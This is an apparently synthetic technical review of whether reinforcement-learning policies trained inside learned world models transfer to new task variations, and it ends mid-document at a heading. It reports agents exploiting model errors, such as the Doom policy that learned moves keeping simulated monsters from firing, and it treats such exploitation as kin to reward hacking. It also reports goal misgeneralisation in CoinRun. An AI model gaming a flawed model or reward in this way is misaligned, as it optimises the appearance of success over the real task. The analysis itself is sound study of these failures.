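# Does behaviour learned only in a world model's imagined trajectories transfer to new task variations?

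## How an agent is trained in imagination, and what counts as a new task variation

Training in imagination is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to act from rewards. The agent practises inside a world model, a neural network trained on recordings of an environment to simulate it, and then acts in the environment itself. The technique is appealing mainly because trial and error with a real robot or car is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, while a learned simulator can run thousands of trial sequences in parallel on one graphics card. But the simulator is learned only from its recordings, and the agent may later meet a level, floor surface or goal that none of them contained.

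### States, rewards and values

At every time step the environment is in some state, such as the square the agent stands on in a maze. The agent picks an action, such as a step to the left, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a number. Often the agent sees only part of the state, such as one screen image, and has to work out the rest from what came before. A policy is the rule that chooses an action based on what the agent has seen. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes the environment, which determines what each action leads to, from the task, which determines what earns reward. For example, making coffee and washing up are different tasks that can be done in the same kitchen.

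The agent aims for a high return, which is the total reward of an episode. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 one step ahead and as 0.35 ten steps ahead. A value function gives the expected return from a state under the agent's current policy. Many methods train two networks together, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the value function. With a critic, the learner can cut a sequence short and use the critic's estimate in place of the missing rewards, which is called bootstrapping.

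*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a learned probability distribution over the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the current state and an action. Repeatedly sampling an outcome from this distribution and feeding it back in with another action produces an imagined trajectory, or rollout.

### Collect, fit, train

The purest form of the procedure has three stages, all of which appear in an experiment with the video game Doom. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described the experiment in a preprint, *World Models* (2018), and then in a conference paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). In the first stage, they collected data by having a policy that pressed buttons at random play 10,000 episodes of a scenario in which monsters shoot fireballs across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives.

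Next they fitted a world model to the recordings and froze it. One network compressed each image into 64 numbers. Another took those numbers, the action and a running memory of the episode, and learned to predict the next image's 64 numbers and whether the player would die.

The policy, which had only 1,088 parameters, was trained after the world model and without playing the actual game. At each step, the policy chose an action and the world model produced the next compressed image, until the simulated player died or time ran out. The trained policy then played the real Doom game.

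Two details of this pipeline matter for transfer. In the first two papers on the Dreamer agent, *Dream to Control* (2019) and *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), imagined trajectories start from states in the agent's own past experience. The policy can therefore practise in a situation far from every recorded state only if a chain of predictions happens to lead there. The policy in these designs also reads the world model's compressed state, not the raw image. After training, the agent still uses the world model to interpret images and retain information from earlier ones, though not to plan ahead. An unfamiliar image can thus produce a misleading state before the policy chooses an action.

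Many systems also run the stages in a loop. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) train DreamerV3's world model, critic and actor concurrently while the agent keeps interacting with the environment. If the policy leads the agent into situations where the model is wrong, the agent soon collects new data there that corrects the model. A permanently frozen model gets no such correction, so good results from the loop are only weak evidence about training in a frozen model.

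### One imagined update, with numbers

Take a recorded state s₀ from a platform game, with γ = 0.9 and a rollout of three steps. The actor chooses to jump. The world model predicts state s₁ and no reward. The actor runs right, and the model predicts s₂ and a reward of 1 for a coin. One more step leads to s₃, with no reward, and there the rollout stops. The critic puts the value of s₃ at 2.0. The estimated return from s₀ is

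0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 0 + 0.729 × 2.0 = 2.36.

Suppose the critic had valued s₀ at 2.0. The imagined outcome was better than expected, so the update makes jumping in s₀ more likely and raises the critic's estimate towards 2.36.

Dreamer agents use a slightly more elaborate target, the λ-return, which blends estimates from every possible cutting point. Leaving aside the predicted chance that the episode ends, Gupta and Lee (2026), in *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

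G_t = r_{t+1} + γ[(1 − λ)V(s_{t+1}) + λG_{t+1}],

where V is the critic's estimate and the last G equals the critic's value of the last state. The computation runs backwards. Let the critic value s₁ at 2.2 and s₂ at 1.4, and let λ be 0.95, the default in the sample code of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Then G₃ = 2.0, G₂ = 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8, G₁ = 1 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 1.4 + 0.95 × 1.8) = 2.60, and G₀ = 0.9 × (0.05 × 2.2 + 0.95 × 2.60) = 2.32.

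Suppose the real game has no coin there and the model imagined it by mistake. With the same critic values and no coin, G₀ drops to 1.47. That is below 2.0, so a correct update would have made jumping *less* likely. The update calculation contains no sign of this error. Over many updates, a policy can drift towards places where the model wrongly predicts high reward, which is called model exploitation.

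### Rollout length is not effective horizon

The rollout length, which is the number of steps the world model runs for, is three in the example above. The effective horizon, which is how far ahead rewards still matter to the agent, is 10 steps, because the weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. People often confuse the two, partly because papers call both "horizon".

In DreamerV3, the effective discount horizon is more than twenty times the length of an imagined trajectory. Hafner and colleagues set γ to 0.997, which gives a horizon of 333 steps, but each imagined trajectory has only 16 states, or 15 transitions. If rewards came at a steady rate, those 15 transitions would account for about 4% of the discounted total (1 − 0.997¹⁵), and the critic would have to estimate the rest. The agent can therefore still pursue something hundreds of steps away if its critic is good.

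Gupta and Lee describe the choice of rollout length as a trade-off. A longer rollout exposes the target to more errors in the predicted dynamics and rewards, while a shorter one exposes it to more of the critic's errors. The critic is far from independent of the world model, since it learns largely from the same imagined trajectories. DreamerV3 also trains its critic on real recorded sequences, at a weight of 0.3 compared with 1 for imagined ones, but recordings of the old task contain nothing about a new variation.

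The effective horizon is partly the designer's choice. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish the horizon used to evaluate a policy from the horizon used to compute it. They show that when the model is estimated from little data, computing the policy with a shorter horizon than the evaluation horizon can produce a better policy.

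### What can be new about a task

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes each version of an environment by its context, such as a level number or a friction coefficient, which stays fixed within an episode but may change between episodes. The agent trains on one set of contexts and is tested on another, with no further learning. For an agent trained in imagination, the training contexts are the ones in the world model's data, so a level that the world model was fitted to is not a held-out environment, even if the policy never practised on it.

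The mildest change is a new starting state, such as entering the same maze from a different corner. Every rule the model has learned still holds, so the only concern is whether the data covered that corner. Even so, Kirk and colleagues cite work in which policies often failed when only the random seed for the starting position was new.

New levels from the same generator are a harder test. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game that builds each level from a seed. The character starts at the far left, with obstacles between it and a coin at the far right. In Procgen, a suite of such games, the usual protocol is to train on 200 levels and test on the full range of levels. The test layouts are new but come from the same distribution as the training layouts.

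*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) studies tasks in which physical properties like gravity or friction vary, the reward stays fixed, and the agent can't observe the change directly. The first frame may be identical to a familiar one, so the agent can only learn that the floor is slippery from the effects of its own actions.

A new goal changes what earns reward but leaves the physics the same. Kirk and colleagues point out that the policy usually needs some signal of the current goal, because otherwise no single policy could do well on all versions of the task. World models are particularly promising here because, as Oh (2026) argues in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, a learned model of the dynamics can serve many tasks if the reward is redefined. But this means training again in imagination under the new reward,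 which is different from, and easier than, getting an old policy to handle the new goal without retraining.

The last kind of variation introduces new rules or new objects, such as a door that now needs two keys or an enemy that appears in no recording. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a maze experiment in which an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. At test time the maze held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time.

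Within each of these kinds, the variation's distance from the recorded data also matters. A friction value between two recorded ones requires interpolation, and one outside the recorded range requires extrapolation. Combining low friction with a heavy load is an intermediate case if the data includes each but never both together.

Success on one kind of change is weak evidence of success on another, because each affects a different part of the system. Altered gravity makes the learned dynamics wrong, while a new goal makes only the reward predictor wrong. The network that compresses the images may fail to represent a new object. In the game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained agents that dodged obstacles capably in newly generated levels, then moved the coin from the end of the level to a random spot. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the far end. The training levels had varied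 in almost every way except the coin's position. When just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, the failure became far rarer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The agents of Langosco and colleagues learned in the real game without a world model, so their result shows how the kind of novelty matters but doesn't directly test learning in imagination. Still, there is no obvious reason why an agent trained in a simulator fitted to levels with the coin always on the right would learn anything different.

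The available tests also cover some kinds of variation more than others. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 vary the starting state or layout and 19 vary the dynamics. Only one varies the dynamics alone, and none varies the reward alone.

Doing well in the environment its data came from doesn't show that an agent can generalise to new task variations. Kirk and colleagues measure generalisation by the gap between return in the training contexts and return in the test contexts. If the two sets of contexts are identical, the gap is zero whatever the agent has learned. A policy that acts at random also has a gap of about zero, so the test return needs reporting too. With a world model, return can drop between imagination and the source environment, and again between the source environment and a held-out one. A small first drop is an achievement that much of the literature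 celebrates. It shows that the model was accurate enough along the paths the policy takes, but it doesn't show how large the second drop will be.

### From Dyna to Dreamer

*On Training in Imagination* (2026) traces the practice to Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna architecture, which alternated between real and imagined experience and applied the same learning rule to both. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested it on a maze of six by nine squares with a reward of 1 at the goal. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, the agent generally found and followed the best route by its fourth trip. Without imagined steps, it took far longer, since it learned about only one more square on each early trip.

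Sutton also changed the maze partway through, and found that an agent that adapts to one kind of change may not adapt to another. When he blocked the short path and opened a longer one, the original version of Dyna earned almost nothing from then on, while two newer versions found the detour. When he instead opened a shortcut and left the old route intact, only the version with a bonus for actions it had not tried in a long time found it. An agent discovers that a path is blocked as soon as it walks into the obstacle, but it can miss a shortcut indefinitely because its model still predicts every step of the old route correctly. All these agents kept learning in the real maze, an advantage that a policy trained on a frozen model does not have.

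In their 2018 Doom experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies entirely in the simulator, at several settings of its temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each predicted step. Scores are average time steps survived, with standard deviations. An episode lasts at most 2,100 steps, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator | Score in real Doom |
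|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the policy was nearly perfect in the simulator but slightly worse than random button-pressing in the game. With so little randomness, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the player did, so there was nothing to learn. In other early runs, the agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting or put out fireballs as they formed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game". More randomness made these tricks unreliable and the simulator harder than the game, and at a temperature of 1.15 the policy did better in the game than in the simulator. With too much randomness, the policy learned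 less.

The result deserves its fame, with two reservations. The best temperature can be identified only from the right-hand column, so choosing it took trials in the real game. The game was also the same scenario the recordings came from, so the experiment measured the drop in performance from imagination to the source environment, but not the drop from there to a new task variation. Ha and Schmidhuber noted that random play gave adequate data only because the tasks were simple. In a harder environment, an agent has to become competent before it can see most of the world, and they expected that data collection and model fitting would have to alternate.

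The Dreamer agents followed this approach. The first version, in 2019, trained its actor by passing gradients of the imagined return back through the world model's predictions. The second, in 2020, played Atari games and held the world model fixed only during each phase of behaviour learning. DreamerV3, in 2023, handled more than 150 tasks with a single set of hyperparameters and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings or a hand-made sequence of easier tasks. All three kept collecting data from the real environment, while Dreamer 4, a later Minecraft agent, learned only from a fixed set of recordings.

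## What error bounds say about planning in an imperfect model

A frozen world model has the same errors throughout a policy's training. Several theorems bound how much those errors can reduce the policy's performance, given how large they are and how far ahead the agent looks. At the horizons modern agents use, the guarantees require extremely accurate models, and that accuracy is hardest to establish for a new task variation.

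### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the difference between a policy's expected return in the real environment and its expected return in the world model, from the same starting state. The only model errors it uses are the largest one-step reward error, ε_R, and the largest one-step transition error, δ. The transition error is the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. If a door opens 90% of the time and the model predicts 85%, the error for that action is 0.05.

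With rewards between 0 and 1, the lemma as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, present it comes to

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²,

where V is the policy's value in the real environment and V̂ its value in the model. The reward error costs at most ε_R per step, so its total grows in proportion to the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). A transition error costs more because it sends the two runs to different places, after which every later reward may differ. There are about 1/(1 − γ) steps at which the runs can separate, and about as many steps of reward to lose afterwards, which is why the horizon enters squared.

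The same pattern holds for rollouts of a fixed length. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a bound on return error that grows linearly with the horizon for reward errors and quadratically for transition errors. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit undiscounted bound of Hε_R + ½H(H − 1)δ over H steps, with rewards of at most 1. For a 15-step rollout like DreamerV3's, this bound multiplies the transition error δ by 105. Over DreamerV3's effective horizon of 333 steps, the multiplier is more than 55,000. Bootstrapping after a short rollout avoids most of this compounding, but the return estimate then relies on the critic.

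At long horizons the classic lemma stops being informative. With γ = 0.99 the largest possible return is 100, yet a transition error of 0.02 gives a limit of 198. Lobel and Parr trace the problem to the usual proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh δ of probability at every step until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They instead track how much the two runs still have in common. After one step at least 1 − δ of the probability overlaps, and after t steps at least (1 − δ)^t does, a quantity that shrinks towards zero but never passes it. The resulting limit is

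|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

In the example above, with perfect reward predictions, this bound is 66 instead of 198. No tighter bound is possible without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr also construct a case that reaches this one. In their real environment, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the model, the agent has a probability δ at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward. At worst, then, a transition error acts like a lower discount factor, since it adds a chance at every step that the rewards stop.

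An agent trained in imagination can face up to twice this loss. The lemma compares a single policy's value in the model with its value in reality, but the agent chooses the policy that looks best in the model over the one that is best in reality. The model may overestimate the first policy's value and underestimate the second's, and Lobel and Parr show that these two errors can add up.

### When small differences grow

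Total variation works well for an environment with a modest number of distinct states, but badly for a robot arm. If the arm moves to 10.00 cm and the model predicts 10.01 cm with certainty, the model has put all its probability on the wrong outcome, and δ is 1. *On Training in Imagination* instead measures transition error as the distance between the predicted and actual next states. Its Lemma 1 assumes deterministic dynamics and uses the largest such distance, ε_dyn, and the largest error in the predicted reward, ε_rew.

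A distance alone doesn't settle the cost, because an error of 0.01 cm might fade or might grow. The lemma therefore uses Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Write L_f for the constant of the dynamics, L_r for that of the reward and L_π for that of the policy. If J is the policy's return in the real environment and Ĵ its return in the model, then

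|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_rew/(1 − γ) + ε_dyn × γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))],

provided that γL_f(1 + L_π) < 1.

The proof compares the real and imagined runs step by step. Suppose their states are a distance d apart at some step. The policy's actions in those two states then differ by at most L_π·d. The dynamics multiply the combined state and action difference by at most L_f, and the model adds a new error of up to ε_dyn, so the distance at the next step is at most L_f(1 + L_π)d + ε_dyn. Discounting multiplies the weight of each later step by γ. If γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1, the weights shrink faster than the distance can grow, and the discounted total stays finite. At 1 or above, the lemma gives no limit, and the paper leaves that case open.

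With γ = 0.9, L_r = 1 and L_π = 0.05, the coefficient of the reward error is 10 for any L_f. If L_f = 1, so that the dynamics never stretch differences, the coefficient of the dynamics error is 0.945/(0.1 × 0.055), or about 172. If L_f = 0.5, it is 0.945/(0.1 × 0.5275), or about 18. Halving L_f cuts the possible damage from dynamics error almost tenfold. Raising L_f from 1 to 1.06 breaks the condition.

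That is a demanding condition for the environments in which people train agents. With the same policy and DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, L_f would have to be below about 0.955, so the environment would have to pull nearby states closer together at every step. A ledge can drive them apart, because an agent may stand at one position and fall from another a millimetre away. A policy that switches abruptly from running left to running right has no finite L_π. The lemma is therefore much more relevant to smooth control problems than to platform games.

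A designer can partly control these constants, because the model may work on a compressed state instead of the raw image. *On Training in Imagination* recommends representations in which the dynamics, reward and policy all have low Lipschitz constants. It warns that such a representation may make the next state harder to predict, in which case the larger ε_dyn can cancel the gain.

The paper tests Lemma 1 on 525 constructed problems, 375 linear-quadratic problems standard in control theory and 150 synthetic ones. The lemma's limit on the difference in return held in all of them, as it should if the proof is right. At the median, the limit was about 65 times the actual difference, or 29 times for the control problems and 286 times for the synthetic ones. In at least one problem of each kind, however, the actual difference came within about 0.1% of the limit. The limit is therefore a poor estimate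 of the typical loss, but a designer can't get a safe limit by dividing it by 65.

Keeping the reward and dynamics terms separate is useful because the two errors can shrink at very different rates. In a small synthetic control environment, the paper found that reward error fell with the number of samples N roughly as N^−0.96 and dynamics error as N^−0.11. Ten times as much data would therefore cut reward error by about 89% and dynamics error by only about 22%. The exact exponents depend on the networks and the environment, but a gap in this direction is plausible because a reward is one number and a state is many. In the worked example, dynamics error also has the larger coefficient.

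Training on more imagined trajectories can't make up for a model that is wrong in a consistent direction. The same paper analyses REINFORCE, a basic policy-learning method that raises the probability of actions that preceded high returns. Random noise in the rewards averages out over many trajectories, but a systematic bias generally shifts the direction of learning by the same amount however many trajectories the agent generates. An agent whose model regularly puts coins in the wrong place will therefore keep learning the wrong behaviour.

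### Exploitation as a wrong ranking

Both lemmas limit how wrong a policy's predicted value can be, but choosing a policy only requires knowing which one is better. Zhu and colleagues prove that a small transition error is neither necessary nor sufficient for ranking choices correctly. An arbitrarily small error can reverse the order of two nearly equal actions, and a model with the largest possible error, a total variation of 1, can still give the exact value of every policy. The second case can occur if a model always predicts the wrong pattern of clouds in a game where clouds affect neither the rewards nor anything that happens later.

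*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines model exploitation by how policies rank. A world model is exploitable if some policy π earns more than another policy π′ in the real environment but less in the model. An optimiser that compares the two inside the model will pick π′, which is worse in the real environment. The definition adapts an earlier one for reward hacking, where a wrong reward function causes the same kind of reversal.

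The paper's main theorem is that exploitation is unavoidable once the set of available policies is rich enough. The exceptions are when all the policies get equal reward in the model, when they all get equal reward in reality, and when their ranking is exactly the same in both.

A policy sets the probability of each action in each state. At any policy, there is a direction of change in these probabilities that raises the real return fastest, and a direction that raises the imagined return fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, so the policies before and after that change are an inverted pair. Inversions can therefore be avoided only if the two directions coincide at every policy where both exist.

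For environments with finitely many states and actions, the paper shows that if the two directions coincide throughout one region of policies, they coincide throughout the whole space, and the model ranks every policy correctly. This is because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the dial settings, and the behaviour of such a function in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere.

"Rich enough" means that the set contains at least one policy together with all sufficiently small changes to it. Restricting the set to good policies doesn't avoid the theorem, which also applies to the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best one, and to nearly deterministic policies. A small neural network in an environment with a vast number of states is outside the theorem's scope, since it can't adjust its behaviour in each state independently. This exception offers little reassurance,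 because the first half of the argument also works when the adjustable parameters are network weights.

For a finite list of policies, the question is open. In the theory of reward hacking, under mild conditions, some imperfect but unhackable reward function exists for any finite list. The paper shows that the analogous result fails for world models. However, its counterexample is fairly benign, because every possible model correctly ranks the three policies in its two-state task.

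### How accurate a model has to be

If almost every imperfect model gets some pair of policies wrong, it becomes more useful to ask how badly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model ε-exploitable if, for some pair, reality prefers one policy by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. Starting from the improved simulation lemma of Lobel and Parr, and assuming that the reward function is correct, it derives a safe horizon,

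H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2.

As long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than H, no inversion larger than ε exists.

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the maximum return is 10. If a designer tolerates inversions of up to 10% of that, ε = 1. At δ = 1/81, the formula gives (2 + √324)/2 = 10, which equals the effective horizon, so 1/81 is the largest transition error for which the guarantee holds. For a 10% tolerance at any discount factor, this limit is δ = (1 − γ)/(9γ).

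| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Largest allowed δ | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.012 | 1 in 81 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.0011 | 1 in 891 |
| 0.997 | 333 steps | 0.0003 | 1 in 2,991 |

At DreamerV3's discount factor, the model could misplace at most about 1/3,000 of the probability for any action in any state. The allowance in the table is roughly inversely proportional to the horizon because the tolerance grows with the maximum return. If the tolerance is instead a fixed amount of reward, the allowance is inversely proportional to the square of the horizon. The paper's rule of thumb for that case is that a model is safe if its effective horizon is below √(ε/δ).

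An example in the paper shows that the formula can't guarantee a smaller loss. An agent receives a reward of 1 per step while it stays in a starting state. One action always keeps it there. The other has probability δ of sending it to a dead end with no reward. The model swaps the two actions. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 1/81, always taking the safe action in the real environment gives an expected discounted return of 10, and always taking the risky one gives 9. An agent trained in the model picks the risky action and loses 10% of the maximum return because the model misplaces slightly more than 1% of the probability for each action.

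A tolerance of 10% also does not guarantee that the agent will lose no more than 10%. An inversion counts only if the model and reality rank two policies in opposite orders, each by a margin greater than ε, so a policy with a slightly lower return in the model may have a much higher return in reality. At the allowed δ, the doubled version of the lemma limits the loss to 20% of the maximum return.

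Models far outside the safe horizon can still be harmless. The paper compares a three-state environment with four models of it at γ = 0.9, all much less accurate than the table requires. A model with δ = 0.64 had inversions of up to 4.35, out of a maximum return of 10. Another with a larger error, δ = 0.81, had inversions of at most 0.66. A third, with δ = 0.14, had none. The authors found the first two by searching through random models, so the figures don't describe typical learned models, but they show that δ is a crude guide to how exploitable a particular model is.

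It is also very hard to verify that δ is small enough. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for how many samples of each action in each state are enough to estimate all the transition probabilities to a given accuracy. For an environment with 100 states and four actions, the formula gives about 260,000 samples of every action in every state to guarantee the δ in the table's first row with 95% confidence, and about 32 million for the second row. Fewer might be enough in practice, but Zhu and colleagues also prove that the number of samples needed to tell a real improvement from a real loss must grow with the inverse square of the size of that improvement or loss. Ordinary recordings visit most states rarely and some never, so they provide far fewer samples than the formula requires.

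### Shorter horizons when data is scarce

A designer who can't improve the model can still shorten the effective horizon, as Jiang and colleagues advise. They treat the problem as overfitting, in which a flexible model fits the noise in a small dataset. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so there is normally one optimal policy whatever the dynamics are. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some set of dynamics. With 10 states and two actions, there are 1,024 deterministic policies, and at least 256 of them are candidates when γ is close enough to 1. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one looks good only because of errors in the estimated model.

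Their limit on the resulting loss has two terms that pull in opposite directions. Write γ_eval for the discount factor that defines success and γ for the one used to compute the policy. The first term is the cost of shortsightedness,

R_max(γ_eval − γ)/[(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)],

where R_max is the largest reward. It vanishes when the two discount factors are equal. The second is the cost of an inaccurate model. It is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)² and to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples of each action in each state, and it also rises slowly with the number of candidate policies. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 shrinks this second term at least a hundredfold, which would otherwise take 10,000 times as much data.

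The same change raises the first term from 0 to 90 when γ_eval is 0.99 and the maximum return is 100, so this limit is no better than the others as a literal forecast. But the trade-off it predicts does appear in experiments. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and two actions, and estimated models from between 5 and 50 short trajectories of random actions. As γ rose, the loss in the true environment first fell and then rose again. The best γ increased with the amount of data, but on average stayed well below the 0.99 used for evaluation. Choosing γ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on recordings left out of the model, came close to the best fixed choice at every dataset size. But we can't tell from recordings of the old task which horizon suits a new one.

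Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, prove that planning with a lower discount factor yields the same optimal policy as keeping the original factor and blending every predicted distribution over next states with one common distribution. This explains why the model with δ = 0.14 in the three-state example was harmless. It blended 70% true dynamics with 30% uniform guessing, so its optimal policy at γ = 0.9 is the one that the true dynamics give at γ = 0.63.

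The blend has the same proportions everywhere, which is a problem because it makes the correction strongest where the data is already plentiful. If the common distribution gets 10% of the weight, the effect is equivalent to adding 100 made-up observations for an action with 900 recorded outcomes, but only one for an action with nine. Rathnam and colleagues show that a lower discount factor performs poorly when some actions have much more data than others, and they propose setting the strength of the correction separately for each state and action. Their finding is compatible with earlier experiments in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), where, with 400 sampled transitions, lowering the discount factor helped more when the data was spread almost evenly over the states.

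Jiang and colleagues proved their theorems for equal amounts of data on every action in every state, and they collected the data for their experiments by taking random actions. But a world model used on a new task variation has usually been trained on thousands of recordings of familiar situations and few or none of the situations the variation will create. A shorter horizon still limits how far errors spread, although it doesn't identify which predictions are unreliable.

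### What the theorems leave open

The inevitability theorem proves only that an inverted pair of policies exists. It does not establish that training will ever compare those two policies or end up at the worse one, and the difference in reward between them may be negligible. But training favours policies whose reward the model overestimates, as the Doom experiment showed. Only experiments can determine how often training ends up at the worse policy and how much reward is lost as a result.

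A more serious difficulty is that δ, ε_dyn and ε_rew all measure worst-case error. Suppose a model of a building is perfect except for one door that nobody opened during recording, and the model confidently predicts the wrong room behind it. That one error makes δ = 1 for the whole model. The safe horizon falls to 1 + ε, so with a tolerance of 10% the guarantee covers less than two steps, even though the error wouldn't affect an agent whose task never takes it through the door.

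Zhu and colleagues replace the worst-case bound with an exact equation. For any policy, the real return minus the imagined return equals the average error at the states and actions the policy visits in the *real* environment, summed over time steps. The error at each point is the mistake in the reward plus the mistake in the predicted value of what comes next. An error about the unopened door therefore counts only if the policy goes through the door, and errors in drawing the clouds never count.

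This is a much better account of when a model is good enough, but it is hard to use in advance. Computing the average requires knowing where the policy will go in the real environment, which is what the model was supposed to predict. Recordings made under an earlier policy show the errors only along that policy's paths. If training in imagination changes the agent's behaviour, or a new level puts the key behind the door, the average will include places where nobody has measured the error.

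Watching the agent fail also may not show whether its model or its decision rule is to blame. Zhu and colleagues construct a family of two-step environments that produce identical records of the agent's behaviour. In some of them the model causes the entire loss, and in others the decision rule does. The model can even be exact for everything the agent does, because the crucial difference is in actions it never takes, so telling the cases apart requires trying those actions.

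They propose accepting a change of behaviour only when the improvement predicted by the model exceeds an estimated limit on the model's error for that comparison. They tested this with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on BFCL v4, a benchmark of calls to software tools. The agent succeeded on 69% of tasks by itself, 22.5% when it always followed the world model, and 78% with the check. The check needs calibration, and its guarantee assumes that the calibration cases are statistically interchangeable with later ones. A new task variation breaks that assumption unless the calibration data includes variations of the same kind.

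The last restriction is that every theorem here compares the model with a single true environment. That environment can be a new variation, but then δ is the distance from the model to the variation, and collecting more data from the old environment won't bring it to zero. Suppose a robot never slipped on the old floor but slips on 5% of its steps on a new one, and the states look the same to it. A perfect model of the old floor has a δ of at least 0.05 on the new one, about four times the limit in the table even at γ = 0.9. Any guarantee for the new floor requires either an assumption about how the floors in a family resemble one another or data that includes slippery floors.

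## Why data from some environments cannot settle what happens in others

Recordings can rule out only the environments that contradict them. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) points out that when the recordings cover only some states or actions, many environments can match the data and still differ elsewhere. More recordings of the same kind make a world model more accurate in familiar situations, but they can't show which of these environments the agent will meet.

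A world model still makes predictions for environments missing from its data, and those predictions depend on the network's design and training. Most networks' outputs vary smoothly with their inputs, so their predictions will probably be right for a friction value between two recorded ones. Far outside the recorded range, two networks that fit the data equally well may make completely different predictions.

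Rewards are ambiguous in the same way. In CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the far right, "touching the coin earns the reward" and "reaching the end earns the reward" fit every recording equally well. Assuming that the world consists of reusable mechanisms doesn't help much, because several ways of dividing it into mechanisms can explain the same transitions (*AnyGoal*, 2026).

Recordings can also be too uniform in their actions. If the recorded player jumps at every ledge, the data contains nothing about walking off one. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) finds that how well data identifies the dynamics depends on the action with the least variation independent of the state. Coverage therefore includes both the environments met and the actions tried in them. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues this partly from experiments with WAKER, which tracks how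 model error differs between training environments.

### An untried corridor

Suppose a robot has recordings of one route to its goal, and that route gives a reward of 6. There is also a corridor that none of the recordings enter. Its reward is either 10 or 0, and the robot considers the two equally likely. The robot learns which it is on its first step inside, and turning back to take the known route subtracts 1 from the reward.

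| Policy | If the corridor pays 10 | If it pays 0 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the known route | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Commit to the corridor | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Look, then decide | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |

A worst-case objective ranks policies by the last column, so the known route comes first. An average-case objective weights each possible environment by its probability. If the robot has to commit in advance, the known route is also best on average, by 6 to 5. But if the policy may be adaptive, meaning that its actions can depend on what has happened so far in the episode, looking first is clearly best on average. The known route still ranks higher under the worst-case objective, because looking first scores 5 in its worst case and the known route scores 6.

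On average, looking beats the known route when the chance of a good corridor exceeds 20%, whereas committing beats it only when that chance exceeds 60%. Looking has this advantage only if the robot can turn back. If the first step is a drop from a ledge, looking is the same as committing and averages 5.

A policy trained in one world model that confidently predicts a single outcome will not learn to look. It learns to walk straight down the corridor, without ever practising turning back, if the model predicts 10, and to stay out if the model predicts 0. To learn the adaptive policy, the agent needs to train on imagined trajectories from both versions of the corridor without being told which version it is in.

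### New levels as hidden information

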